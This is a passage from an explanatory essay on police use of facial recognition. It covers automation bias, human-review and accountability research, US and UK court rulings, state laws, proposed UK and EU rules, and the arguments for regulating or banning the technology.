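Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Investigators of a wrong arrest can likewise ask how much time, information and authority the officer had, and who decided that.

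### Whether requiring a human reviewer makes matters worse

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions based solely on an algorithm, some protect officials' freedom to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

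Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask, because they fail to spot an algorithm's errors and override it in the wrong cases. Green also argues that oversight requirements therefore legitimise faulty tools. An agency can adopt software it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that a person will check it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Workload adds to the problem, since overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as Green told the Financial Times (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

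The first claim is too strong if it applies to everyone. Hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed miscalculated risk scores, and facial examiners pick far fewer wrong faces than ordinary staff do. Green's evidence is better read as a reason to doubt that an untested reviewer can do the job.

The legitimising effect is harder to test, because we would need to know whether an agency would have rejected the software without the promise of human review. Officials do use human review as a reassurance. In the Home Office's November 2026 announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supported live facial recognition "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". He also asked for legal safeguards and independent oversight.

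Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before a democratic body approves its use. For the UK's national database, this would have meant testing the operators as well as the software. The proposal wouldn't remove human review, which defenders can argue is better than none because even the untrained volunteers in Edakoth's experiment rejected most of the software's false matches. Elected bodies, like human reviewers, can approve things without much scrutiny, so the proposal depends on somebody reading the evidence critically.

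### What people must be accountable for

Holding officers responsible prevents wrong arrests only if it makes them check more carefully beforehand. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability makes people more careful, using students who had an imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part.

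Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Those held accountable only for how fast they responded or how well they steered did not benefit in the same way. ICE's reported target of eight arrests a day makes agents accountable for how many people they arrest rather than for whether they identify them correctly.

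The result was less clear with professionals. In the experiment where airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, making some pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an organisation can get the same improvement by making people feel accountable.

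Wider research on judgement helps explain the difference. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of experiments. They found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed people whose views they don't know, and who care about accuracy and how the decision was made. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it. Being accountable to a supervisor who is impatient for an arrest therefore encourages a detective to agree with the match.

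Accountability for results can also backfire. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who expected to explain their method made better-calibrated judgements: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Accountability for outcomes alone did not improve calibration.

In a lawsuit, a court judges the officer years after the arrest, and only if the victim learns of the face search. Fargo's new rule requires a supervisor to confirm the independent evidence before a case goes to a prosecutor, which is closer to what worked in the laboratory. The rule will work best if the supervisor has no stake in closing the case. None of these experiments involved police officers or face matches, so a department would still have to measure whether the supervisor's sign-off changes anything.

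### What American courts have decided

American officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In Osorio v. Kilmer, Detective Ryan Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Alain Vizcay Osorio hadn't shown such a violation. ID Tech reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer immunity at this stage on 6 November 2026 and let the claims of false arrest and malicious prosecution go ahead.

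Meredith held that an uncorroborated AI conclusion can't justify an arrest, and also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge's warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, but that protection can fail if the officer misled the judge, including by leaving out important facts. A warrant may therefore do little to protect a detective if the judge never heard about the face search.

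The ruling is limited because the judge, in deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit, had to assume that Osorio's factual claims were true. Osorio still has to prove them, and Kilmer can raise immunity again later. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it doesn't rest on anything specific to AI. The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that sues officials over civil liberties, reported a similar win for a client whom police had mistaken for another woman despite what her lawyer called "obvious evidence".

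Courts have not settled whether a sufficiently accurate match could ever establish probable cause on its own. Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *Plausible Cause* that police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. On this view, a match alone is not enough even if the software is right 95% of the time, because probable cause is not a matter of statistics. Florida v. Harris (2013) offers a possible reply. The US Supreme Court allowed a trained drug-sniffing dog's alert to establish probable cause if tests had shown the dog to be reliable, though no one can explain exactly what the dog smelled. But police relying on this comparison would need tests of the software's reliability on the kind of picture they had used, and they rarely have those for CCTV stills.

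A victim who wants a city to change its rules has to show that the city itself was at fault. In Nevada, Jason Killinger was held for 12 hours after a casino's system flagged him as a "100 percent match" for another man. He first sued the arresting officer, and a federal judge later let him add the city of Reno to the suit, according to Futurism. He can now try to prove that the city's practices caused the arrest, which is harder than proving that one officer made a mistake.

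Courts can also suppress evidence, which bars prosecutors from using it. In NACDL's *State v Tolbert Brief*, defence lawyers argue that an Ohio court was right to suppress evidence because a detective had deliberately or recklessly made false statements in a warrant application that relied on a face match. The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when they filed NACDL's *Ohio v Tolbert Brief* (2026). Suppression gives police a strong reason to be candid with judges, but it can also free a guilty defendant, and it does nothing for an innocent one whose case never goes to trial.

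Breaking a department's own policy usually has weaker consequences. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a model policy on facial recognition under which a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. The League's earlier version, *Facial Recognition* (2023), also stated that the policy did not increase employees' civil liability "in any way". Such clauses are understandable, since a city might otherwise avoid writing strict rules for fear of lawsuits. The clauses can't block a claim like Osorio's, which rests on the constitution. But a victim who can prove only that an officer ignored the lead-only rule may have no case.

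### State limits on searches and arrests

Several states have put limits on police facial recognition into law. They restrict different stages of an investigation:

| State and year of the law | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Washington (2020) and Colorado (2022) | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell defendants about it |
| Maine (2021) | Police may search only in serious cases, and a match alone can't justify an arrest |
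| Virginia (2022) | Police may not use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause |
| Montana (2023) | Police generally need a warrant before running a search |
| Maryland (2024) | Police may search only for listed crimes, and need independently obtained evidence besides the match |

A "sole basis" rule has the same gap as police policies with that wording, because an officer may count a line-up as the other basis. Maryland's wording is stronger, but a court would still have to decide whether a witness who picks a lookalike has provided independent evidence.

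Virginia's rule could hide a weak case. It forces police to find other evidence but also keeps the match out of the application. If the other evidence is a line-up, the judge may not know that a face search came first. A better rule would require the officer to disclose the match without letting it count towards probable cause. New Jersey is considering its own limits on face matches in arrest warrants, and a committee there had advanced the bill by November 2026, according to ID Tech.

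Kentucky requires police to have a policy on facial recognition but leaves much of the content to them. The model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but each agency sets the figure. It also requires agencies to keep records of searches under the rules on exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that favours the accused. These records could help people like Osorio if the defence receives them.

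### The High Court's ruling on London's cameras

The main recent case in England concerns live facial recognition. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, told him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

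The claimants argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to scan and whom to look for. Human rights law allows the police to interfere with privacy only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's rules too vague in a case brought by Ed Bridges. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), London's policy was materially different. It permits live scanning only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be present.

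The force identifies hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each on three years of crime data, as William Page explains on Inforrm, a media law blog. Hexagons that score in the top quarter for their local command's area qualify, and police also draw on their operational experience. The claimants thought this experience too subjective, but the court took it to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than an officer's hunch.

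The ruling leaves much of the argument about live facial recognition open. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether it is a good policing tool, and they did not decide whether any particular operation was necessary. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or brought a claim under the duty to consider equality. The court accepted that the force may have used the same watchlist in two places, but treated this as a question of how officers had applied the policy. It also declined to speculate about permanent cameras such as those in Croydon.

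The court found no breach of either claimant's rights. But the policy it examined dates from September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so the court did not endorse how they handled his match. Page reports that Thompson intends to appeal, which would require a court's permission. It is unclear whether he has obtained it.

Police in England, unlike those in the United States, have no qualified immunity, which makes the law on wrongful arrest more favourable to victims in that respect. The chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful acts, and the police must show that they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, though this is not a demanding standard. Choudhury's claim for damages could test whether a match and an officer's glance at two photographs meet it.

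### What the UK government plans

The government responded to a public consultation in November 2026 with plans for a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. A single independent watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. If a force failed to comply, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology.

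The law would also limit facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. How much this restricts the police depends on the wording, because a wanted person could be on almost any busy London street.

William Webster holds one of the existing oversight roles, Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. He welcomed the plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, how the rules will bind businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. In mid-November the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, so none of the plans were in force.

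The Home Office's announcement concentrates on bias testing and on where police may scan, and doesn't mention corroboration before an arrest. Choudhury's arrest followed a search of a stored image, so limits on where police may point live cameras would not have prevented it. The promised code of practice could address corroboration, for example by requiring officers to record an alibi check before they arrest anyone found through a face search.

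### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act (2024) is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Companies that sell high-risk systems, which include most systems for identifying people from a distance, must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since trained doctors still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

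The Act also forbids organisations to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Research suggests that the checks need to be separate. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews working together in a flight simulation missed events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. In the face-matching tests by Phillips and colleagues, combining two people's independent ratings improved accuracy. However, where EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and immigration authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

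For searches of stored images, the Act bars police from making a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based on the match alone. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned live scanning by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnap victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes.

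### The case for regulated use

Police argue that facial recognition finds dangerous people they would otherwise miss. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Home Office reports that police used it at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. On this view, clear rules help the police too, because officers now have to work out their powers from several different laws.

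The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area around the Croydon cameras fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. These figures don't show what would have happened without the cameras. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison, covering 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities that adopted the technology had larger falls in serious violence and murder, without greater racial disparities in arrests for violence. But an earlier study of American police agencies by some of the same researchers linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests. Both studies are observational, and cities that buy the software may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

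Supporters of regulation add that a ban wouldn't end mistaken arrests, because detectives would go back to relying more on witnesses and tips, which also lead police to innocent people. The case for regulation depends on police following the rules, and the Washington Post's findings on corroboration are the main evidence that they don't.

### The case for prohibition

Campaigners for a ban object to surveillance as well as errors. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) that police could track almost anyone cheaply and in secret, because people can't easily hide or change their faces and governments already hold huge collections of photographs. Hartzog and Selinger expected limited uses to expand until people accepted constant surveillance as normal, so they saw rules for "responsible" use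 as a step towards that outcome.

Carlo told the High Court that live scanning risks a "chilling effect" on protest, and she has avoided events where police were using it. Scanning can deter people in this way even if the software never makes a mistake. Making it more accurate would address complaints about wrongful arrests, but it would also strengthen the objection to surveillance.

Supporters of regulation can reply that police could also misuse phone location data, and that courts limit this by requiring warrants. Campaigners would answer that a camera scans every passer-by before police suspect any of them. Not all critics ask for a complete ban. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports a joint letter in which digital rights groups set out the "minimum, necessary" protections they want in the UK's new law.

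### Which rule addresses which failure

The main proposals act at different points between the search and the trial:

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Wrong matches and mass surveillance | It removes the risk where police obey it | Searches that another agency runs, and the leads police lose |
| Warrant before a search | Trivial or abusive searches | Little evidence on wrong matches | A lookalike in a justified search |
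| Mandatory corroboration | Arrests of lookalikes | Alibi or location evidence would have cleared people in many known cases | Line-ups that officers count as independent |
| Disclosure to defendants | Weak matches hidden behind later evidence | Robert Williams learned of two failed searches only by suing | Harm before disclosure, and early guilty pleas |
| Independent testing | Inaccurate or biased software | It exposed the bias in the UK's national database | Poor pictures, weak reviewers and skipped checks |

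Police sometimes get around bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both banned the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A warrant rule is meant to stop police from searching without good reason. But a judge can agree that police have good reason to identify a burglar on CCTV without knowing whether the software will return the right person.

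Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police reports can omit the use of AI, so disclosure depends on the defence finding out about it. In State v. Arteaga (2023), the defence knew about the face search that had led to the defendant and could ask for details. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide them, including information about the software's error rates.

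Testing reveals problems but doesn't force anyone to fix them. British police chiefs raised the threshold after the laboratory found bias, then lowered it a month later. Testing therefore protects people only if somebody has the power to act on the results, which the UK's planned watchdog might have.

Requiring corroboration is the most direct way to prevent the arrest of a lookalike, though nobody has published a before-and-after study of such a rule. Its value depends heavily on enforcement. Suppose searches produce 80 wrong candidates, and a proper check of alibis and location records clears 90% of them. Eight innocent people remain under suspicion if officers always check, but 44 do if officers check only half the time. That is slightly more than the 40 who would remain if the software made half as many errors and officers did no checks.
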